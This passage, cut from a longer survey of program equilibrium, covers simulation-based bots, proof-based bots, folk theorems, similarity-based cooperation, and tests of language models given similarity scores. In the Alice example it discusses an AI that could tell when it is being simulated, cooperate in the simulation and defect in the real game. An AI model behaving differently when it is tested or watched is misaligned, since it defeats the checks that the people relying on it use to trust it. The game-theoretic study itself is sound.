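2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with ε-grounded FairBot's code as its input, and copy the result.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs Row's program again. Each run makes an independent random draw, so the probability that the chain of simulations is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)^n. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

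A chain averages 1/ε = 20 runs, counting the first. Its length has no upper limit, but only about 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs.

When two ε-grounded FairBots play each other, the chain of simulations ends only when one run cooperates without simulating its opponent. The run before it copies that move, as does every earlier run, back to the program that is actually playing. The two programs therefore cooperate with certainty, even though each run has only a 1 in 20 chance of doing so without a simulation. The value of ε affects only how long they take.

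Oesterheld compares the program to *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that ends the chain corresponds to the first round. In the one-shot game, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. Oesterheld uses the same method to turn other repeated-game strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move into programs for one-shot games.

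### When defecting does not pay

Suppose Column submits ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that defects against it with probability d. Column's program defects only if it runs Row's program and that run defects, so it cooperates with probability

y = 1 − (1 − ε)d.

The simulated run makes its own random draws, so Column's act is independent of what Row's program does in the actual game. Row cooperates with probability x = 1 − d, and Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2y − x, which simplifies to

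U₁ = 2 + d(2ε − 1).

If ε is below 1/2, every increase in d lowers Row's payoff. If ε is exactly 1/2, Row gets 2 whatever d is, and if ε is higher, Row does best by always defecting. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium when ε ≤ 1/2. With ε = 0.05, a player who switches to always defecting expects a payoff of 1.1 instead of 2.

The two programs may use different values of ε, as long as neither is above 1/2 and at least one is above zero. A program with ε = 0 is the simple copying program, which halts against ε-grounded FairBot but not against a copy of itself.

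For other payoffs, always-defect expects εT + (1 − ε)P against ε-grounded FairBot. This is no more than R if

ε ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

Oesterheld's 2022 note on the compatibility of cooperating programs uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which this limit is 2/3.

The condition ensures that a player can't gain by always defecting, but with some payoffs a player can still gain by defecting some of the time. If the temptation payoff is 10 and the others stay the same, always defecting gains nothing when ε is at most 1/9. But with ε = 0.05, a program that defects half the time expects about 3.4, compared with 2 for cooperating and 1.45 for always defecting. Compared with mutual cooperation, the program gains 8 when it defects on a cooperator and loses 2 when it cooperates with a defector. A small enough ε prevents every profitable deviation only if T + S is less than 2R, that is, if mutual cooperation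 gives the players more in total than one exploiting the other.

### Exploitability, robustness and cost

ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against always-defect it cooperates with probability ε, so its owner expects 1 − ε, or 0.95 when ε is 0.05. FairBot gets the full 1 if its proof system is sound. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01 but raises the average number of runs in self-play to 100.

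ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with every program that is certain to cooperate with it, however complicated that program's code is, while DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Like the proof-based programs, ε-grounded FairBot is unaffected by details such as extra spaces in its opponent's code.

Running time is a more serious weakness. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Daniel Filan says it seems wasteful for two programs to keep simulating each other until one happens to stop. Two proof-based programs need only find the proof that they cooperate, which does not take longer as one tries to reduce the loss to defectors. Oesterheld replies that software could analyse the two programs before running them. If it detected two ε-grounded FairBots, it could output C immediately, because the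 chain of simulations always ends in cooperation.

A time limit can also prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the resulting move, or defects if the simulation hasn't finished. It cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if the simulation returns cooperation in time, but the simulation may take too long.

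The post also describes attempts to avoid nested simulation. One program runs the opponent against always-cooperate and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent can read which program it is facing, so it can defeat this test by cooperating with always-cooperate and defecting in the actual game. Another program edits the opponent's code so that every simulation of the editing program returns C, then checks whether the edited code could still defect. This works against ε-grounded FairBot, but two copies of the editing program defect against each other because neither contains a simulation to replace.

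Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with always-cooperate and so gives up the payoff of 3 it could get by defecting. Oesterheld tells Filan that he is not sure how bad this is, because an opponent that always cooperates may be part of a larger plan. For example, a player could draw a program at random from a list that starts with always-cooperate. Each later program runs the opponent against the program before it on the list and copies the opponent's move. Suppose the player picks always-cooperate with probability 0.05 and the next program with probability 0.0475. An opponent that defects only against always-cooperate gains 1 in the first case and loses 2 in the second, for an average loss of 0.045.

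This argument holds only if the other player might have such a plan. Oesterheld agrees that one should try to exploit unconditional cooperators when they probably come from people who have not understood the game. Writing a program that does this in a principled way is hard, because the program would have to work out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Simulating the opponent against always-defect does not settle this, because the opponent can detect that it is facing a different program.

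### Cooperation between different kinds of program

Two players who have both read about program equilibrium might still choose different programs, one based on proof and the other on simulation. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other:

1. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, whether it cooperates without looking or copies FairBot.
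3. PA can prove both of these statements from the programs' code. It therefore proves that if "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

The argument is almost the same as for two FairBots, because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whenever FairBot does. Randomness causes little difficulty, since one can treat ε-grounded FairBot as a deterministic program that also receives an infinite string of random binary digits. If ε = 1/32, for example, it cooperates without simulating its opponent when the first five digits are all zero. The proof in PA then needs only two cases: strings that start with five zeros and strings that don't.

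CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. Its proof is even simpler because step 2 already establishes that implication.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against always-defect, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with always-defect and so fails this test. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect against always-defect with probability at least θ. The modified PrudentBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε.

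The following table gives payoffs for ε = 0.05, using the original PrudentBot.

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff against ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Always-cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

Oesterheld concludes that, if ε and θ are low enough, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. If two players each picked one of these four programs at random, both would always get a payoff of 2. If they each picked one of four versions of CliqueBot at random, both would get 1.25 on average.

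Players who have not agreed on a program can therefore still cooperate if both choose from this group. The result mostly leaves out limits on proof length. Oesterheld considers this harmless for FairBot but notes that the details matter more for PrudentBot.

### Simulating more than one opponent

In a game with three players, each program would ideally simulate both of the others. Cooper and colleagues show why the obvious extension of ε-grounded FairBot fails. If each run simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε, then with ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 further runs on average, and the runs multiply faster than they end. Let f be the probability that a run and all the runs it leads to eventually finish. Then

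f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

When ε is below 1/2, the program halts with probability ε/(1 − ε), the smaller solution. With ε = 0.05, it halts only about 5% of the time.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough in some games. In a three-player dilemma, suppose each player who cooperates gives everyone 1, including themselves, while each player who defects keeps 2. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, no player gains by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes every other player, so no program needs to know who defected first.

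Other games require punishing a specific player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players a payoff of 3, or defect and take 8. Player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection.

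### What shared randomness makes possible

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and uses the sequence to determine which round of an imagined repeated game it is in.

Take ε = 0.05 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so each program concludes that it is in round 4. It then reconstructs the earlier rounds:

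1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence that starts at 0.02. They see a number below ε at once and act without simulating anyone. This is round 1.
2. It runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.88. They conclude that they are in round 2 and simulate round 1 before acting.
3. It runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.31, which gives round 3.
4. It now has a record of three rounds and chooses its own act in response.

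Every simulation removes at least one number from the sequence, so the nesting here is at most three levels deep. A simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game that might end at any time does not know which round is the last.

These programs can use strategies that ε-grounded FairBot cannot, such as defecting forever once anyone has defected, which requires a record of more than the last act. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. For small enough ε, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach with correlated acts, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. In the dilemma with a temptation payoff of 10, for example, the shared numbers can replace the joint coin toss that gives each player 5 on average.

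The programs may also have private random numbers, which other programs cannot reproduce. A player could use these to make a defection unpredictable. The simulations therefore report whether a program has used its private numbers, so that the others can punish it for doing so.

These programs halt with probability 1, but their expected running time can be infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, because each round has only one distinct run per player. If the programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

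The method requires more coordination than ε-grounded FairBot, since the players must use the same random sequence. They must also use the same ε for the match with a repeated game to hold. If they choose different values, the programs still halt, but the folk theorem no longer guarantees the intended outcome. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems in general, because they also show that programs can sustain outcomes barely better than the worst punishment.

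### What is lost without it

If the programs don't share a random sequence, each can pass its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. The simulations still halt, but the two players' programs now simulate different histories. Row's simulated history may include a defection that Column's does not, and neither history has to match what the players actually do.

This matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player's payoff is then the sum of two terms, one set by each player's action. For all such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, covering payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently and that give each of them strictly more than their minimax value. Programs can therefore sustain mutual cooperation and unequal payoffs such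 as 1.2 for Row and 2.4 for Column.

The three-player game with targeted punishment has the same property. If player 2 defects, they gain 5 but risk losing 3 to player 1's punishment and another 3 when player 3 stops cooperating. Defecting does not increase player 2's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6.

In other games, a player can profit from defecting with a low probability. A deviating program can base its choice on a random number that stays the same in all the rounds its opponent simulates, so either all the simulated rounds show the defection or none do. If the program defects with probability q, the opponent detects this with probability at most q, independently of whether the program actually defects.

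A trust game shows the effect. Row has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to Column. Sending doubles the money to 6, and Column can keep it all or return 4. Both do better if Row sends and Column returns 4, for payoffs of 4 and 2, than if Row keeps the money. Suppose Row's program simulates Column's once and sends the money only if Column returns 4 in the simulation. If Column keeps everything with probability q, Column expects

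(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which reaches 2.25 at q = 1/4. Column therefore gains by cheating a quarter of the time.

Row can prevent this by simulating Column twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if both simulations return 4. Column's expected payoff is then (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is highest when Column never cheats. The programs halt because Column can submit a program that always returns 4 and never simulates Row. If both programs needed several independent simulations of each other, the number of runs could multiply again.

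Cooper and colleagues use a three-pirate game to show that simulation-based programs without shared randomness cannot achieve some outcomes. The pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and each of the other two pirates independently detects this with probability 3/4. The other two both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1's expected payoff is 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1's expected payoff is still about 10.66, because the rules favour pirate 1 when several pirates defect. With shared randomness, the other two would see the same defection and hire lawyers together.

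More elaborate simulations do not help, because a program can only respond to what others do at shallower levels of simulation. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its program reaches level t, the deepest level it reaches at least three quarters of the time. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach level t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at level t + 1, and deterring that would require pirate 1's program to reach level t + 2 just as often, which contradicts the definition of t. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulation-based programs can sustain in this setting.

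### When simulation has a cost

If each simulation reduces a player's payoff even slightly, two ε-grounded FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. Always-cooperate also gets 2 against ε-grounded FairBot, without simulating anything, so a player would switch to it. The other player's best response would then be always-defect. CliqueBot avoids this problem if comparing two texts reduces the payoff only slightly, because it defects against always-cooperate.

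*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a different game, in which only one player can simulate the other and gives up some payoff to do so. The simulator learns what the other player will do, then chooses the action with the highest payoff. This cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the simulator would defect whatever the simulation showed. Simulation can help when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator doesn't trust the other player.

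In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6, otherwise trusting it. Her expected gain is then $16,250, and the company's is $25,000.

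When simulation is cheaper, the AI defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more. At a cost of $3,500, the AI would defect 3.5% of the time. Alice must still simulate with probability 5/6 to make the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because the company's payoffs do not depend on what she pays. If simulation cost Alice nothing and the AI could tell when it was in a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the actual game. Kovařík and colleagues therefore assume that the AI cannot tell or cannot react.

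They also find games in which simulation makes both players worse off. This happens when cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

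## When prediction is imperfect

Players who can't read each other's full code may notice a deviation only some of the time, learn only how similar the other player is to them, or have only a probability for each program they might be facing. Whether they can still cooperate depends on how often they make mistakes and what kind they make.

### How often a deviation must be detected

Suppose Column cooperates with fellow conditional cooperators and always recognises them. If Row switches to a program that defects, Column detects this with probability q and defects too, but otherwise cooperates. Row then gets 1 with probability q and 3 with probability 1 − q, an average of 3 − 2q, compared with 2 for remaining a conditional cooperator. Cooperation is therefore stable only if q ≥ 1/2.

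For other payoffs, deviating earns qP + (1 − q)T, which is no more than R if

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a deviator gains by escaping detection, and the denominator is how much detection reduces their payoff. If the temptation payoff were 10, Column would have to detect eight out of nine deviations. The same condition limits ε for ε-grounded FairBot, because that program fails to respond to a defector with probability ε.

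The evidential argument for cooperating with a similar player requires a 3/4 chance that the two players match, because a mismatch can also leave a cooperator facing a defector. To compare the two thresholds, let a be the probability that Column mistakes a cooperator for a deviator and defects. Row then expects 2(1 − a) from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when q − a ≥ 1/2.

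| Deviations detected, q | Cooperators wrongly suspected, a | Row's payoff from cooperating | Row's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |

The third row shows the 3/4 threshold, where Column is equally likely to misjudge a cooperator and a defector. In the last row, Column catches nine defectors in ten but suspects so many cooperators that Row does better by defecting. Gauthier's condition for partly readable players also reduces to q > 1/2 if everyone else is a constrained maximiser and constrained maximisers always recognise each other.

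### People who think their intentions show

People can sometimes tell from someone's manner that they are about to defect. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use this to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments. They call players *translucent* if they believe that others may notice when they change their plans. Only the player's own belief matters in this definition, whereas Gauthier used the word for people whose dispositions others can actually recognise.

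In this version of the dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Row intends to cooperate and believes that Column will cooperate with probability β. Row also believes that if Row switched to defection, Column would notice with probability α and then defect too.

1. If Row cooperates, Row expects βb − c.
2. If Row switches, Column cooperates only if Column was going to anyway and doesn't notice the switch. Row therefore expects (1 − α)βb.
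3. Cooperating is at least as good when αβb ≥ c.

With the payoffs used here, b is 2 and c is 1, so the condition is αβ ≥ 1/2. If Row is certain that Column intends to cooperate, this reduces to the detection threshold, α ≥ 1/2. If β is 0.7, α must be at least about 0.71. If β is below 1/2, Row should defect even if Column would notice every switch, because Column probably won't cooperate.

In most of these experiments, anonymous players use computers, so the belief that others can notice a change of plan is false. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry it over from everyday life, where it is often true. They cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes led people to contribute more to a common fund and litter less.

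In a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% defected when they did not know. Translucency can explain this, because someone who already knows the other player's choice need not worry about how that player will react. The difference is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, even if they are generous, because someone who would defect after learning either choice should also defect before learning which it is.

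People also cooperate more when the benefit is larger relative to the cost. In one experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost, nearly 80% cooperated. At that ratio, αβ has to reach only 0.1. But Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that experimenters still need to establish whether people believe they are translucent, and how large α is. They also find that a rival theory, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever does worst, predicts the same general patterns in social dilemmas.

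### Similarity thresholds

Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, explains cooperation by how similar people think they are. In his theory, a player estimates the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and cooperates if this exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. This threshold has the same formula as the evidential one, so it is 3/4 for the payoffs used here.

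In an experiment, 215 undergraduates played a dilemma with a threshold of either 0.63 or 0.8. The experimenters also varied how similar the opponent seemed. The table shows the share of students who cooperated.

| Threshold | Opponent seemed less similar | Opponent seemed more similar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 34% |

Students cooperated more when the opponent seemed more similar and when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether individual students compared an estimate with a threshold.

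*Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) defends a similar hypothesis, that people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond to the situation as they do. It reports three studies that use a modified dilemma to test this hypothesis against its rivals, and argues that only this hypothesis fits the data.

The paper concedes in a note that the choices of the two players in a pair are uncorrelated, because they act independently. The correlation is in the players' expectations, since someone considering cooperation expects more cooperation from others than someone considering defection does. This can be reasonable for a player who doesn't know how common cooperation is, because their own inclination is some evidence about other people. An observer who already knew the overall rate of cooperation would make the same prediction about Column whatever Row did.

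### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Similarity may also make people more generous. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday, even though a shared birthday doesn't help predict how a stranger will play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fischer's students might therefore have cooperated because they expected a similar opponent to match their choice, or because they liked that opponent more.

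Paul Christiano separates three reasons to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma:

- *Kindness.* Row cares about Column's payoff.
- *Correlation.* Row's choice is evidence about Column's choice, because they make decisions in similar ways.
- *Reciprocity.* Row's choice is evidence about what Column predicted, and Column cooperates with players whom it expects to cooperate.

With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs Row 1 and gives Column 2. Let k be the value that Row places on each unit of Column's payoff, relative to Row's own. Let s and t be the increases in the probability of Column cooperating that Row's cooperation indicates, through correlation and reciprocity respectively. Row should then cooperate if, approximately,

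k + s + t > 1/2.

Three reasons that are each too weak alone can therefore be enough together. For example, Row should cooperate if k, s and t are all 0.2. The formula is only approximate because a kind player would also mind that Column loses 1 by cooperating.

Game theorists define the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that they already include kindness, which makes k zero. In an experiment with money payoffs, k may well be positive.

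Two copies of the same program in separate rooms can be correlated without either predicting the other. Reciprocity doesn't require similarity, so Howard's forecaster may work quite differently from the slower program whose move it matches. Detection and translucency involve reciprocity, while Fischer's threshold involves correlation. Correlation and reciprocity are not always easy to separate, since a habit of cooperating may already reflect a guess about what other people are like.

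A causal decision theorist ignores correlation, and usually ignores reciprocity too once Column has made its prediction. An exception is when Column predicts by simulation, because the player might be the simulated copy, whose choice affects what Column does.

Reciprocity gives a selfish player little reason to cooperate if predictions are poor. Suppose opponents can tell only that Row belongs to a group of 100 people who all look alike to them, and each opponent cooperates with a probability equal to the group's true rate of cooperation. If Row cooperates instead of defecting, that rate rises by 1/100. This adds 0.02 to Row's expected payoff, but the act of cooperating subtracts 1.

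But each of the 100 members gains 0.02 from this, for a total of 2. Someone who cares equally about everyone in the group therefore has reason to cooperate. This also holds in larger groups, where each person gains less but more people benefit. The kindness is towards people whom opponents can't distinguish from Row, not towards Column. The argument also requires opponents to estimate the group's behaviour accurately, and Christiano describes his own analysis as very rough.

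### Programs that see only how different they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive a single number measuring how different they are from each other. A mediator might supply this number. One reason to study this case is that reading an opponent in full may be impractical for neural networks. A network might have to take in an opponent at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

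In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the perceived difference is at most that threshold and defects otherwise. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn independently for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, there is no gap and the error never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2.

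1. The gap between the thresholds is now x.
2. Column cooperates if x plus its error is at most 1. This has probability 1 − x.
3. Row cooperates if x plus its error is at most 1 − x. This has probability 1 − 2x.
4. With the payoffs used here, Row expects 1 + 2(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2, the same as before.

When Row lowers its threshold, Column's cooperation falls half as fast as Row's, but each unit of Column's cooperation adds 2 to Row's payoff, while each unit of Row's own subtracts 1. Row's payoff therefore stays the same until it has lowered its threshold by 1/2. At that point Row always defects, so lowering the threshold further just makes Column defect more. Raising the threshold also makes Column defect more. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium, but only a weak one. If the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, Row would get 3 − x by lowering its threshold by x, compared with 3 for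 keeping it.

The players are also in equilibrium if both submit any other threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if both submit 0.4, each cooperates 40% of the time and expects a payoff of 1.4. If both thresholds are zero or below, both programs always defect, which is an equilibrium too.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve and the payoffs are those used here, both players submit the same threshold in every equilibrium, and that threshold is no higher than the curve's peak. Each program then cooperates at most half the time, so neither player's expected payoff exceeds 1.5, however small the typical error is.

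They also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax value, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. The construction resembles CliqueBot's, because the measure is 0 if both players submit the prescribed programs and 1 if either deviates. For example, Row could always cooperate in equilibrium while Column cooperated only two thirds of the time. But this measure hardly tracks similarity, since it can be 0 for the players' two different programs and 1 for two copies of one of them.

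More natural measures exclude such unequal outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the measure treats both players alike and that no program seems more similar to a given program than its own copy does. They also assume that a program can look as different as possible from its opponent without restricting how it acts. They prove that an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. This is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other player's program. The theorem addresses the folk theorem's problem of too many unequal outcomes, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

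### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Players may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where an act is a mathematical function and can be more or less cooperative. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and full mutual defection −5. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −6.

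The two networks received a noisy measure of how different they were and took turns adjusting to improve their own payoffs against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network that cooperates only with similar opponents does well against another of the same kind, but defecting is at least as good against other networks, so neither network gains by being the first to adopt this strategy.

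In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the measured difference was small and move towards defection as it grew. The networks then learned against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

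The preliminary training gave the networks the pattern they had failed to find by themselves. They cooperated almost fully at first, but somewhat less as they learned against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to distinguish a copy from a random network may not prepare a program for a skilled opponent that tries to exploit it.

### Language models and similarity scores

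Kundu and colleagues tested how nine AI language models respond to a similarity score. They gave each model the payoffs used here and told it to maximise its own points. They also said that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was a certain percentage similar to the model's own. Each model made ten decisions at each score.

Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They first reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores and never at 100%. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated or defected largely at random at every score.

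Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept to describe this behaviour. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise won't change. If both are cooperating, switching to defection gives an expected payoff of 3 − 2b, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate, so cooperation is stable when b ≥ 1/2. This is the same as the detection threshold, but here the other player switches because the players are similar, not because it has noticed anything. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 2b, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium when b is above 1/2, whereas in the program game it always is.

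When models explained their reasoning, many treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. They usually assumed that an agent who didn't match them would defect, which also gives a threshold of 1/2. A few assumed that such an agent would do the opposite of what they did, which gives a threshold of 3/4. In another version of the game, each player got 3 more points if the other cooperated, which lowers the threshold in Kundu and colleagues' concept to 20%. Three of the five models they tested on this version switched to cooperating at much lower scores, as the concept predicts.

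Other results suggest that the models didn't always treat the score as evidence. Some cooperated less when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar. Some also cooperated when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and a player who cooperates because of such a score is easy to exploit. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored these random scores, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%.

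Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. On a very difficult exam, the models' answers differed so much that they defected against each other almost every time, and their average payoff was 1.02. When each model instead estimated their similarity by reading the other's answers and reasoning, the average payoff was 1.62. The models judged themselves more similar than their answers indicated, though they had become no more alike.

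### Conditional disclosure of private information

Players can also be uncertain about each other's circumstances. Suppose two states, Row and Column, dispute territory worth 10, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 2. Column is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. Column knows which, but Row knows only that Column has a 60% chance of being weak.

A strong Column expects 6 from war and a weak one expects 2. If Row offers 6, Column accepts in either case, and Row keeps 4. If Row offers 2, a weak Column accepts and Row keeps 8, but a strong Column goes to war and Row expects 0. Row makes the lower offer because it yields 4.8 on average, compared with 4 from the higher one, and this creates a 40% chance of war.

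If a strong Column could prove its strength, both sides would prefer a settlement that gave Column 7 and Row 3. But an inspection that proved Column's strength might also show Row where to attack, so Column may refuse to be inspected. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only if the other program will respond suitably. Here, Column's program would disclose its strength only if Row's program would then offer 7 and not use the information to attack.

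DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such programs can avoid the waste caused by private information. Column must be able to prove what it discloses, because a weak Column would also want to claim strength. Row's program must also be binding, or Row could read the disclosure and attack anyway.

### Programs that receive a belief about their opponent

In the partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a probability distribution over its possible opponents, called its *belief*. A *transparency map* specifies which belief the program receives for each actual opponent.

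An ordinary program can be adapted to this setting by adding a level of *caution*. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.5 to its opponent being another DupocBot, 0.3 to always-cooperate, and 0.2 to always-defect. It can prove that the first two would cooperate, so the total is 0.8. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

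This version of DupocBot can be exploited. Its proofs about the possible opponents are correct, but if it receives this belief when the actual opponent always defects, it cooperates and gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem about when partial transparency makes no difference. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any act, some other program meets two conditions:

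- The opponent receives the same belief about it as about the original program.
- It performs the chosen act when it receives the given belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria without randomisation.

1. Take any such program equilibrium, and suppose that Row could do better in the base game by switching to some other act while Column's act stayed the same.
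2. Row can submit a different program that performs the better act and looks the same to Column.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it performs the same act.
4. Row therefore gains by switching programs, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.
5. The same argument applies to Column, so each player's act must already be the best response to the other's.

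In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection satisfies this condition. Players may still know a lot about each other, such as which company wrote the other's program and in what language, but this doesn't help if a cooperating program and a defecting one could share all these features. But a single number can be enough if it changes whenever a player becomes less cooperative, as in the threshold example.

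Tests of Row's program, like simulations, can deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the actual game.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem covers only cases where a player can change any act unnoticed. To study intermediate cases, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs, including always-cooperate, always-defect, DupocBot and CupodBot. They used payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. With these payoffs, detection lowers a deviator's payoff by 3 instead of 2, so in the simple detection model Column would need to catch only one deviation in three.

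The *transparency level* is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. At level 0, a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, and at level 1 it knows exactly. A program might narrow down its opponent's identity without learning how the opponent will act, so the level is not the probability of detecting defection.

Duclaux and colleagues tried two ways of making programs hard to tell apart. In the behavioural version, two programs are similar if they act alike against most opponents. In the syntactic version, they are similar if turning one program's code into the other's takes few edits. For each version, they increased the transparency level in steps of 0.01 and repeated the calculation for several levels of caution.

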